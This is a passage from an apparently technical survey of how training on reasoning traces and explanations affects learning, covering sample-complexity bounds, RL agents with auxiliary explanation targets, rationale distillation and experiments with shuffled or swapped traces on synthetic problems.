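3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them matches throughout is at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)).
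4. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

Suppose there are a million rules, the acceptable failure probability is 5%, and every bad rule gives the wrong answer to 1% of problems. The numerator is then 13.8 + 3.0 = 16.8, and the number of examples needed depends on how often the traces of bad rules differ from the true traces.

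| Training data | Highest chance that a bad rule matches one example | Information | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 99% | 0.010 | 1,673 |
| Traces that are the same for every rule | 99% | 0.010 | 1,673 |
| Traces of bad rules differ on 10% of problems | 90% | 0.105 | 160 |
| Traces of bad rules differ on 50% of problems | 50% | 0.693 | 25 |
| Traces of bad rules differ on 99% of problems | 1% | 4.605 | 4 |

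When the traces differ on half of all problems, every bad rule has a chain-of-thought risk of at least 50%. So if a learner's rule reproduces both the trace and the answer on more than half of the problems, it must answer at least 99% of all problems correctly. Joshi and colleagues' argument would guarantee this accuracy only if the rule also reproduced 99% of the traces.

The second row of the table describes boilerplate. If every rule produces "Let us work through this carefully" before its answer, the learner has more text to reproduce, but the text doesn't eliminate any rule, so the learner still needs 1,673 examples. A trace merely adds an imitation target when some rule with too many wrong answers would have produced exactly the same traces. This can happen even when traces vary from problem to problem. If H allows any way of producing traces to be combined with any way of answering,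 it includes rules that pair h₀'s traces with wrong answers, and the gain disappears.

At the other extreme, one example is enough if its trace states the whole of h₀. Between the extremes, a trace that contains the answers to T independent problems is worth about T answers. The definition does not require a trace to make sense to a reader, so even scrambled steps could help if they still differ between good and bad rules.

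### How tight the bound is

Altabaa and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that the number of examples any learning method needs depends on I(ε). With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability that some rule with an error of at least ε fits all the data is at least δ. In the example above, this threshold is 298 for answers alone and between 4 and 5 for traces that differ on half of all problems.

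The gap between 298 and 1,673 arises because the lower bound is based on a single bad rule, while the upper bound is calculated as if all million were equally hard to reject. Suppose one bad rule produces the same traces as h₀, and the traces of all the others differ from h₀'s on half of all problems. The formula still gives 1,673 because it uses the smallest information for any bad rule, but by direct calculation 299 examples are enough. The formula can therefore understate the benefit of traces when only a few bad rules are hard to detect.

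Another lower bound grows with the number of clearly different rules in H and allows for noise. It uses the average information between pairs of rules, not the minimum, so it may not match the upper bound. It accounts for noise with a factor that measures how well a learner can still tell two different outputs apart. If there are 1,000 possible combinations of trace and answer, and noise replaces 1% of the observed combinations with random ones, the factor is about 11.4. At 50%, it falls to about 3.5, which can roughly triple the minimum number of examples.

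### Automata and threshold rules

To test the theory, Altabaa and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule simple enough for a computer to check every candidate. They repeated each experiment 500 times with new data, and each time the learner picked at random among the rules that fitted its data.

One simulation used finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states according to a fixed table. An automaton's answer is whether it ends in a particular state, and its trace is the list of states along the way. With four states and two symbols, the table has eight entries, each one of four states, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible automata. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning to answer perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with traces than without. The measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

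Longer strings made each trace more valuable, because a longer run uses more of the table. Other tests used only the first few states of each run. Showing more states always added information, but the gains levelled off, and most of the information was in the early part of the trace.

The other simulation used iterated linear thresholds. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the previous eight bits is at least zero, and the bit produced after 16 steps is the answer. The weights can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the measured saving was about fivefold. The benefit is much smaller here partly because any rule that gives wrong answers does so on at least 5% of inputs, so the learner can rule it out fairly quickly from answers alone.

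These results support the formula for two gains of very different sizes. They provide less evidence about neural networks, which do not choose at random from a complete list of rules that fit the data. In a talk on the work, Altabaa and colleagues said that the information can also be estimated from samples, which could let developers compare ways of producing traces before training on them. For a neural network, this would require solving an optimisation problem to find the bad rule that is hardest to detect.

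### Mixed data and new kinds of problem

Traces are expensive, so a developer may have a few worked examples and many bare answers. If there are k bare answers for each worked example, the required number of worked examples is

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (kε + I(ε)).

In the example with a million rules and traces that differ on half of all problems, the learner needs 10 worked examples and 1,000 bare answers when k = 100, or 25 worked examples without the bare answers. One trace is worth about 69 answers here, so traces are the better purchase only if each costs less than 69 answers.

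The theory also extends to tests that differ from the training data. The bad rules are then those that give too many wrong answers on the test problems, while the information measures how often they match h₀ on the training problems. The guarantee that traces provide at least ε of information no longer holds. For example, if no addition problem in the training data requires a carry, a rule that mishandles carries can match every trace, and more examples of the same kind will not reveal the error.

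With suitable training data, though, traces can support generalisation to problems of any length. In a four-state automaton, every reachable state can be reached within three symbols. A random string of five symbols therefore uses any given reachable entry of the table with a probability of at least 1/16, and the trace shows that entry. By the formula, about 225 such traces are enough to learn every reachable entry with 95% probability. The learner can then answer correctly for strings of a million symbols. In simulations with training strings of length five, the information stayed fairly high as the test strings grew longer.

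This works because an automaton with a correct table makes no errors that could build up. When a model learns its steps only approximately, more traces can temporarily make it worse. Takanami and Pehlevan found that when each training problem contains little data, adding traces can increase the error over long runs before reducing it. Their model could represent the correct procedure exactly, but had not yet seen enough data to learn it.

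### What the theory leaves out

The guarantee that traces never hurt assumes that some rule in H can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case where one rule gets every answer right but no rule reproduces a single trace. Every rule then has a chain-of-thought risk of 1, so fitting the traces gives the learner no reason to prefer any of them, although training on the answers alone would succeed. A small model trained on traces too intricate for it may face a milder version of this problem. For cases where no rule reproduces the traces, Altabaa and colleagues define a different measure, the smallest increase in chain-of-thought risk that comes with an increase of at least ε in wrong answers. The number of examples needed grows with one over the square of this measure, which can be zero.

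Correct traces can also be hard to learn from when they come from several sources. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, studied training sets in which two sources reach the same answers by different steps. Either source's traces would be easy to learn from alone. But if the choice of source depends on the problem in a complicated way, no efficient algorithm can reliably do even modestly better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Real training sets do mix sources. MathInstruct, for example, combines 13 sets of rationales, including written explanations and executable programs.

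Language models also choose their tokens at random, whereas h₀ always writes the same trace for the same problem. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) analysed a model in which each token of a trace is drawn at random. Learning the probability of each answer from answers alone takes at most about T/ε times as many examples as learning it from traces to a somewhat stricter accuracy. For some sets of rules it does take that many, so traces can still be very valuable when they are random.

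The largest omission is probably optimisation. Chain-of-thought information measures whether the data determine a good rule, but a training algorithm may still fail to find that rule. For threshold rules with unrestricted weights, Joshi and colleagues (2025) showed that a moderate number of answers is enough in principle, but that under cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn from answers alone. With traces, an efficient algorithm exists. The fivefold saving in the simulation therefore does not include what may be the greater benefit of traces for rules of this kind.

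The same is true when transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn parity, the task of saying whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two subsets give different answers on half of all inputs, so by the formula about 55 random answers should identify the hidden subset of a 50-bit input with 95% probability. But Wen et al. (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, found that a transformer needs exponentially many examples to learn parity without traces but only polynomially many with them. The answers contain enough information, so the traces must be helping the training process use it.

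The theory is also hard to apply to large networks. Adding rules to H can only reduce I(ε), and a flexible network can represent a rule that writes every trace correctly but then gets slightly more than 1% of the answers wrong. With that rule in H, the information at ε = 1% falls to about 0.01 and the predicted gain disappears. Altabaa and colleagues analyse learners that prefer simpler rules, but their bound still uses the minimum over all of H. If traces do reduce the number of examples that large networks need, part of the reason must be that training favours networks whose answers follow from their traces, and the theory does not explain why it would.

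The theory also does not establish that a learned trace is faithful. A learner with a low chain-of-thought risk will usually write valid traces if its training traces were valid, but it may still compute its answers differently from how the traces describe. The theory distinguishes rules only by their answers and traces, so a model that relies on its written steps and one that ignores them count as the same rule whenever their outputs match.

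## Explanations used only during training: ambiguous tasks and small language models

A network could learn to write good explanations and still choose its answers by some unrelated rule. The theory of chain-of-thought information does not rule this out, so we need experiments to find out whether learning to explain changes what a network does. In the simplest experiments, researchers train a network on explanations as privileged information, then test only its answers or actions.

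### Predicting explanations as an auxiliary task

*Tell me why!* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studies reinforcement learning agents in a simulated room with four objects. The agent earns a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as a green object among three purple ones. The other features, such as shape and texture, occur in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find the unique one.

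During training, the agent also has to predict explanations that a program generates. When the agent is next to an object, the target is a description, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent has chosen, the target is a reason, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Predicting these sentences is an auxiliary task, meaning that it earns no reward and serves only to improve what the network learns. In the two-dimensional version of the room, the total loss is roughly

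L = L_action + L_image + 0.033 × L_explanation.

L_action is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_image measures how badly the network reconstructs its input image, and L_explanation is the sum of −log P over the words of the explanation.

A shared encoder and memory process the images, and separate branches use the result to choose actions and to predict explanations. The agent never reads the explanations, and its predictions do not feed into its actions. Learning to predict explanations can still influence its actions by changing the shared part of the network. The explanation branch can predict "triangle" only if the shared part represents shape, which the action branch can then use too. After training, the agent can act without the explanation branch.

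In the two-dimensional room, agents trained with explanations found the odd one out 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In a harder three-dimensional version, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, where choosing at random would succeed about 25% of the time. Without explanations, the two-dimensional agents learned to notice unique positions and, to some extent, unique colours, but hardly learned to use shape or texture. When only position and colour mattered, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them.

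### When several features earn the same reward

These results show faster learning of a task that the rewards already define. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made the rewards ambiguous. In every training room, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and the other three matched each other. An agent could earn the full reward every time by looking for only the unique colour, only the unique shape or only the unique texture.

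In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned. Some agents had trained without explanations, and the others with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture.

| Feature named in the explanations | Choices that followed it (%) | Same choice by agents without explanations (%) |
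|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95.5 | 55.4 |
| Shape | 87.5 | 24.2 |
| Texture | 86.2 | 15.4 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The standard deviation across runs was at most 2.9 points with explanations and 7.6 without, far smaller than these differences.

This is strong evidence that explanations can determine which rule a model learns when the answers fit several. The rewards could not have determined this, because all three rules earned the same reward in every training room, and more rooms of the same kind would not have helped. The result also cannot be a side effect of training on more text, because the three groups with explanations had text of the same form and similar length, yet each followed the feature named in its own explanations.

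The explanations also did not logically determine which feature an agent would use to choose. An agent could have described shapes perfectly and still chosen by colour, with full reward and no explanation loss. The agents mostly did not do this, presumably because both branches used the same internal features. Still, about one in eight of the shape group's choices did not follow shape.

### Whether the explanation has to be a reason

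Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls on their other tasks to narrow down what the agents needed. Random explanations unrelated to the room did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from having another prediction task. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing led to slower learning. Reconstructing the image gives the network much more information at every step, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help, and it did harm when the agent also had to predict them, perhaps because the agent could just copy them.

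In the ambiguous task, learning to label shapes might have been enough to make agents in the shape group choose by shape, even if they learned nothing about why they received a reward. These agents learned to predict both "correct because" sentences and plain descriptions of objects, and both mentioned only shape. In the ordinary two-dimensional task, agents did learn from descriptions alone, though more slowly than with both kinds of sentence. Lampinen and colleagues also expect that predicting the relevant features without language could work.

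Reasons did matter in a harder task, where only one feature counted in each episode and the agent had to find out which. In three practice rounds, it could use a "magic wand" to change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. A final round, worth ten times as much, tested what it had discovered. On the hardest version, agents trained with both descriptions and reasons succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 24.6% for agents trained with neither. Reasons alone produced some learning on these levels, but descriptions alone produced none. The reasons named the feature that counted, so the agent had to work out which feature that was to predict them.

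A program with built-in knowledge of the task generated all of these explanations without mistakes. The agents began with no knowledge of language and saw similar sentences many times. A person explaining a real task would give far fewer explanations and might not know which feature should matter.

### Reasons and ambiguous examples in a language model

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy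 went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

This looks like the result with coloured shapes, but documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next. We could conclude that the reasons changed what the cheese conversations taught only if the documents and conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the documents alone raised pro-American answers by 20 percentage points and the conversations alone raised them by 5, the two together would have to raise them by more than 25. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that the combination generalised better than the documents alone, but that comparison does not account for the effect of the conversations alone.

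*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) therefore repeats the experiment on six models with all the combinations. It finds strong evidence that the documents have a direct effect, but only weak evidence that they change what the fine-tuning teaches. The results vary a lot between models. Some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, so the reproduction is close but not exact. For now, the cheese experiment provides much weaker evidence than the agent experiment does that reasons can settle the meaning of ambiguous examples.

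Other recent work is more favourable. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on data with strong misleading correlations and tested them on data without those correlations. On all three datasets, a method that learned from provided explanations was more accurate than training without them.

### Early disappointments with language models

Lampinen and colleagues' success was surprising given earlier work on language. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed studies that had trained language models to produce human-written explanations along with their answers, and found none that reported an improvement on the task. They thought it possibly concerning that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without affecting its performance on the task. One reason they considered is that a pretrained model may already know, or be able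 to infer, the information in the explanation.

They judged that explanations would be more useful as inputs. Their system stores the explanations from its training data and retrieves those that seem relevant to each new problem. Nobody has to explain the new problem, but the model reads old explanations at test time, unlike in the agents' auxiliary task.

A synthetic counting task tests when retrieving explanations helps. Each problem is a list of 20 integers that begins with a code such as 962. The explanation for that code gives two pairs of numbers, such as (80, 40) and (17, 27), and another number in the list indicates which pair to use. If it indicates (80, 40), the answer is 1 when the list contains more 80s than 40s. With 500 codes and ten examples of each, a model without explanations reached about 62% accuracy, and one with retrieved explanations reached more than 98%. With ten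 times as many examples, the model without explanations reached only 87%.

Unlike Lampinen and colleagues' explanations, the retrieved explanations did not resolve the ambiguity in the training data. When both pairs of numbers always pointed to the same answer in training, the model did not learn to rely on the right pair. Its accuracy was about 75% on test problems, where the pairs agreed only half the time. A model that answers 1 whenever either pair points to 1 would get the same score, because it would be right whenever the pairs agree and on half of the other problems.

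Explanations that listed only the right pair also failed when the two pairs were unrelated in training, so ambiguity was not the only obstacle. Each of these shorter explanations gave the model just two more integers next to a long list of integers, though people would find them clearer.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest why explanations should have different effects as inputs than as targets. A network can fit every training answer without using an explanation it receives as input, but it cannot predict an explanation without representing what the explanation describes. This would explain the contrast between the two ambiguous tasks, although the networks, tasks and explanations also differed.

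Hase and Bansal found no gain from retrieval on three real datasets. Two of the datasets had only about 200 explanations each. In the third, e-SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has about 549,000 examples with human explanations, so a shortage of explanations cannot account for the lack of gain there.

### Distilling step by step

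Two years later, using rationales as training targets did produce gains. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales, then trained much smaller models, mainly a T5 with 220 million, to reproduce them. In one problem, the task is to work out how much more carpet is needed to cover a room of 11 by 15 feet if the owner already has 16 square feet. The label is (11 × 15) − 16, and the rationale adds that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

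The student learns two separate tasks, and a prefix on the problem tells it whether to produce the label or the rationale. The loss is

L = L_label + λ L_rationale,

where each term measures how badly the student predicts the tokens of that output and λ sets the weight of the rationales. At test time, the student receives only the prefix for labels, so it answers at once. As with the agents, the rationale can affect the answer only through the parameters that both tasks share.

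The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent after training on all the data. The last column shows how many fewer examples a student trained with PaLM's rationales needed to beat one trained on the full dataset with labels alone.

| Benchmark | Labels only | Rationale and label as one output | Separate tasks, 20-billion-parameter teacher | Separate tasks, PaLM as teacher | Examples saved with PaLM |
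|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 87.5% |
| ANLI (a harder test of the same kind) | 43.6 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 75% |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 25% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 62.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 20% |

The savings in data are more striking than the gains in accuracy. On e-SNLI, the student trained with rationales needed about 69,000 examples to overtake one trained only on labels for all 549,000. But adding the other 480,000 examples raised the rationale-trained student's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. When extra examples add so little, matching even a small advantage in accuracy takes a great many of them. On ANLI, the improvement is large in both data and accuracy.

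Rationales may have helped here, when human explanations had not, because PaLM's rationales passed on knowledge that a small model lacked. The smaller gains with the 20-billion-parameter teacher fit this explanation, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest that PaLM's rationales were better. Separating the rationale from the label also mattered, since a student that had to write both as one output lost most of the benefit. However, some of the earlier unsuccessful studies had also treated explanation as a separate task, so separation cannot be the whole difference.

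The loss does not require a student's rationale to agree with its label, so the rationale is weak evidence of how the student reached its answer, even if learning to write rationales made the answer more accurate. *Reason2Decide* (2025) criticises the method for this lack of agreement and trains rationales and labels to match. Hsieh and colleagues did not try rationales with scrambled or irrelevant words, so their results alone cannot show which part of a rationale helped.

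### Which part of a rationale helps

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) examined which parts of the rationales matter. They trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on multiple-choice questions about common sense, elementary science and simple physics. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the rationales. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale is that bodybuilders are typically stronger.

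In some versions, the student learned to write the rationale before the answer. In others it learned to write the answer first. A rationale after the answer cannot help the model compute that answer, and at test time the model can stop before writing it. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three models and three datasets:

| Text added to the answer in training | Text before the answer | Text after the answer |
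|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Full rationale | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Rationale with its tokens shuffled | 32.7 | 72.0 |
| 15 key tokens from the rationale | – | 74.2 |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | – | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | – | 64.8 |

Every model did better on every dataset when the rationale came after the answer instead of before it, so most of the gain did not depend on reasoning at test time. Most of it did not depend on grammar or order either, since shuffled rationales placed after the answer kept about 86% of the gain. Shuffling rationales placed before the answer badly hurt performance, because the student then had to write the shuffled text and base its answer on it.

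The words themselves did matter, since words that merely had similar meanings to the answer added nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues chose the 15 key tokens by estimating how strongly each token of a rationale affected a model's answer. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster", which connect the bodybuilder to the pitch. People were worse than this automatic method at picking the important words. On the physics questions, their choices gave an average of 73.4%, compared with 76.9% for full rationales and 69.8% for none.

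Extra computation alone helped less than real rationales. When GPT-2 learned to write meaningless filler tokens before its answer, its accuracy rose, but the gains stopped at about 11 tokens and accuracy never exceeded the level reached with real rationales.

So a handful of relevant words seems to be enough to help the student, without an argument. Simply repeating words from the question and the correct option might be enough, since the rationales usually did this, while the student's ordinary target was just the option's letter. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test this possibility. Their questions also need little more than one connecting fact. In a longer calculation, the order of the steps carries information, so shuffling might hurt performance more.

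A later study of larger models found that the coherence of the text mattered more. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Adding explanations to the ratings improved the predicted ratings for all three qualities on all six datasets, or 18 comparisons in total.

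Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words and tested the models' ratings of naturalness on seven sets of conversations. The average squared error was 0.0179 for models trained on ratings alone and 0.0124 for those also trained on real explanations. Random dictionary words reduced the error to 0.0168, about a fifth of the improvement from real explanations. Random words taken from explanations of conversations with the same rating reduced it to 0.0150, a little over half of that improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, and those with explanations did not.

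These random words came from other conversations, whereas Wadhwa and colleagues had shuffled each question's own rationale. Shuffled rationales may therefore have done so well because their words were relevant to the question. But Shah and colleagues did not shuffle each conversation's own explanation, so their results do not show how much of the remaining gain came from relevant words and how much from coherent sentences. The exact reasoning cannot have mattered much, because explanations of the rater's confidence worked about as well as explanations of the rating.

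The size of the student model may matter too. In *Show Me How It's Done*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024) found that detailed explanations helped smaller models more, while larger models gained almost equally from explanations of any form or length. This would make sense if larger models can fill in missing details themselves.

Correct, detailed explanations can even make a model worse than short answers alone would. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trained models on tasks such as parsing sentences with a given grammar and finding paths through a network of points. Some models learned only the short answers, and others learned every step of a correct algorithm, such as each point that a path search visits. The models that learned the steps did worse both on varied reasoning problems and at predicting ordinary web text, even when both groups had the same training budget. Shortening the steps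 did not reverse this. The record of a path search is mostly bookkeeping, which may be of little use in any other task, whereas a rationale for the baseball question gives the one property that connects the question to its answer.

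## Synthetic problems with detailed, scrambled and swapped steps

When a question needs only one connecting fact, a small model can learn almost as much from a few relevant words in any order as from a full rationale. Longer calculations are a harder test of whether the steps matter, because each step uses the result of an earlier one. A program that generates the problems can also generate the correct steps, so researchers can change the training traces in precise ways and check every trace a model writes.

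### More detailed steps

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied compound tasks, which combine several simpler ones. Models trained only on answers were almost perfect on familiar kinds of problem but failed badly on new combinations, even after more than ten million examples. Models trained on traces generalised better, and smaller steps in the traces improved generalisation further. Trace training could also match answer-only training with up to 80% less data. Wang and colleagues argue that the steps force a model to learn which parts of a problem depend on which.

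Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, looked at how this happens during training. They invented 1,000 entities and trained small transformers on every individual fact about them. The compound questions in training covered only 90% of the entities, and the test asked the same kinds of question about the others. The models had therefore seen all the facts they needed but had never had to combine them. All of them answered perfectly for the familiar entities. For the others, their accuracy in per cent was:

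| Task | Trained on answers | Trained on steps and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three | 91 | 96 |
| Sort three entities | 18 | 92 |
| Follow two relations in a row | 0 | 100 |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 |

A question with two relations might ask which city Alice's employer is headquartered in. Once the model has written the employer's name, it has only one more fact to look up. In the last task, the models got 93% of the intermediate steps right but could not pick out the one entity that appeared in both lists of candidates, and other trace formats did not help. Written steps evidently help little if one of them is still too hard.

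Accuracy on the new entities followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the number of training steps t:

accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))).

L is the highest accuracy the model approaches, t₀ is the number of training steps it takes to reach half of L, and k sets how steep the curve is. For sorting three entities with the largest training set, L = 0.906, k = 6.45 and t₀ = 55,000. The formula gives an accuracy of 11% after 27,500 steps, 45% after 55,000 and 79% after 110,000. For sorting five entities, t₀ rose to 118,000.

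Pengmei and colleagues compare traces to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering the barrier to it. The curve fits their data well, but the analogy fits less closely. It implies that more data should speed up learning, yet for five entities the fitted rate fell when they doubled the compound data. They attribute this to noise.

Partway through training, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong trace. This mismatch later disappeared, but it took longer on harder tasks. A developer who stops training as soon as the answers are good may therefore end up with a model whose traces are still wrong. Pengmei and colleagues call the mismatch unfaithfulness, but they measured something closer to validity.

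### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Finer steps also make traces longer, which has a downside. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) measured it in *Boule or Baguette?* using 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that a computer can check. They fine-tuned pretrained models to classify statements as true or false, either immediately or after writing the proof. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

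The effect of traces depended on the task's breadth and depth. Tong and colleagues call a task broad if it contains many different statements of a given size, and deep if its proofs take many steps. Models that wrote proofs usually generalised better on broad, shallow tasks, but models that answered directly did better on narrow, deep ones. Their advantage reached 50 percentage points on statements about the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two), whose proofs can be exponentially long.

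This is surprising, because writing down the steps seems like it should help most when a problem has many of them. The result is partly explained by unfinished proofs. Models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong true-or-false judgements, but on deep tasks they often did not finish the proof. The steps may have been useful, but the models may not have been able to keep writing them reliably enough. A true-or-false choice may also favour direct answers more than an open question would.

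Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simpler task that they could analyse mathematically. The task has B separate chains of D symbols, and a one-layer transformer must predict whether one symbol leads to another. As B grew, the accuracy of direct answers over longer distances fell in proportion to 1/B², while accuracy with traces stayed level. Increasing D instead favoured direct answers. A network four times as wide could learn chains four times as long with direct answers, but only twice as long with traces. The trace lists a whole chain, so the one symbol that settles the question is harder to pick out when chains are longer. This differs from failing to finish a proof, so the task supports the general pattern more than it explains the results in logic.

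### Fitting a task with fewer parameters

A trace gives a model much more text to reproduce, so we might expect it to make training harder. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that good traces make it easier. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a given model reaches a chosen accuracy. If A(d) is the accuracy on the training problems with d trainable parameters and τ is the threshold, then

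d_int = min {d : A(d) ≥ τ}.

To vary d, Prasad and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the thinnest version trains 2,000 numbers instead of a million. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on grade-school problems with 14 kinds of training text, using the same threshold for all of them. These are some of the results, with accuracy averaged over six test sets:

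| Training text | Parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2 |
| Answer and filler tokens | 2,730 | 8.2 |
| Short trace | 3.9 | 32.6 |
| Short trace with four steps from other problems | 2,730 | 21.4 |
| Short trace, half of the examples wrong | 2,730 | 20.6 |
| Trace of unrestricted length | 2.1 | 42.0 |
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.5 | 46.2 |

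(The first figure exceeds the size of the model because LoRA at its fullest trains two large matrices for each original one.)

Ranking all 14 kinds by intrinsic dimension gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.75. Trace length predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24. Prasad and colleagues think that good steps connect the question to the answer, so a small change to the pretrained model is enough to fit them all.

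The correlation is impressive but partly expected. A kind of trace gets a low intrinsic dimension only if it lets the model answer the training problems accurately, and such a model will usually do well on similar test problems too. The measure also doesn't identify what makes a step good. Traces don't always simplify a task. On a set of puzzles about rotating cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, training on answers alone needed the fewest parameters and gave the highest accuracy.

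### A word problem with checkable steps

Steps taken from other problems clearly did harm in that experiment, but the model also had the right steps to learn from. Puduppully and colleagues went further and replaced whole traces. They used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems. One problem gives these facts, slightly reworded:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
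- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has, which doesn't depend on the walruses. To keep the numbers small, iGSM replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23. There are 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, and each has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

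The reference trace solves this problem in five steps, each of which names a quantity, gives it a letter and computes it. Because iGSM records which quantities each step requires, the validity checker can catch mistakes that do not change any number. This problem has 21 manatees (A) and 21 salivary glands (Q), so a trace that adds A instead of Q to the number of ilea gets the right total but fails the check. The checker does not test how a step combines its inputs, so a valid trace occasionally ends in a wrong answer.

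Puduppully and colleagues trained transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million problems that needed up to 15 operations. The same generator produced all the problems and answers, and only the traces differed. The tests included problems with 20 to 23 operations, more than any in training.

### Scrambled and swapped traces

Some models trained on clean traces and others on traces swapped in from unrelated problems. For the shuffled versions, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

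| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

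Swapped traces did not help on familiar problems, where accuracy was 82% with them and 88% with no trace. Both scores are high partly because nearly half of these problems need at most four operations, and a model can solve those without writing anything. On problems needing ten operations, accuracy was 100% with clean traces, 58% with no trace and 37% with swapped traces.

The swapped model's traces were useless because they barely depended on the problem. It wrote nearly the same few lines about canned peas and chicken wings for a problem about shark bones and one about the animals in a newt enclosure. In training, the problem gave no clue about which other problem's trace would follow, so the model learned to produce a typical one. Such traces are close to the boilerplate in the theory of chain-of-thought information, which rules nothing out.

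Shuffling the first 10% of sentences made no clear difference. Accuracy at 23 operations rose from 58% to 60%, but this is too small a change to interpret, because two models trained on clean traces differed by more than ten points at that level. The shuffling affected about 21% of the tokens, since it had to cover whole sentences. But the first sentence of a trace can only define a quantity that depends on no other, such as the 18 ilea, so scrambling it destroys little of the calculation.

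Shuffling 30% does more harm, presumably because the shuffled part now includes results that later steps need. Even so, this model solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model without traces. None of its traces could pass the check, because each began with a shuffled part, but the intact steps that followed could still carry out much of the calculation.

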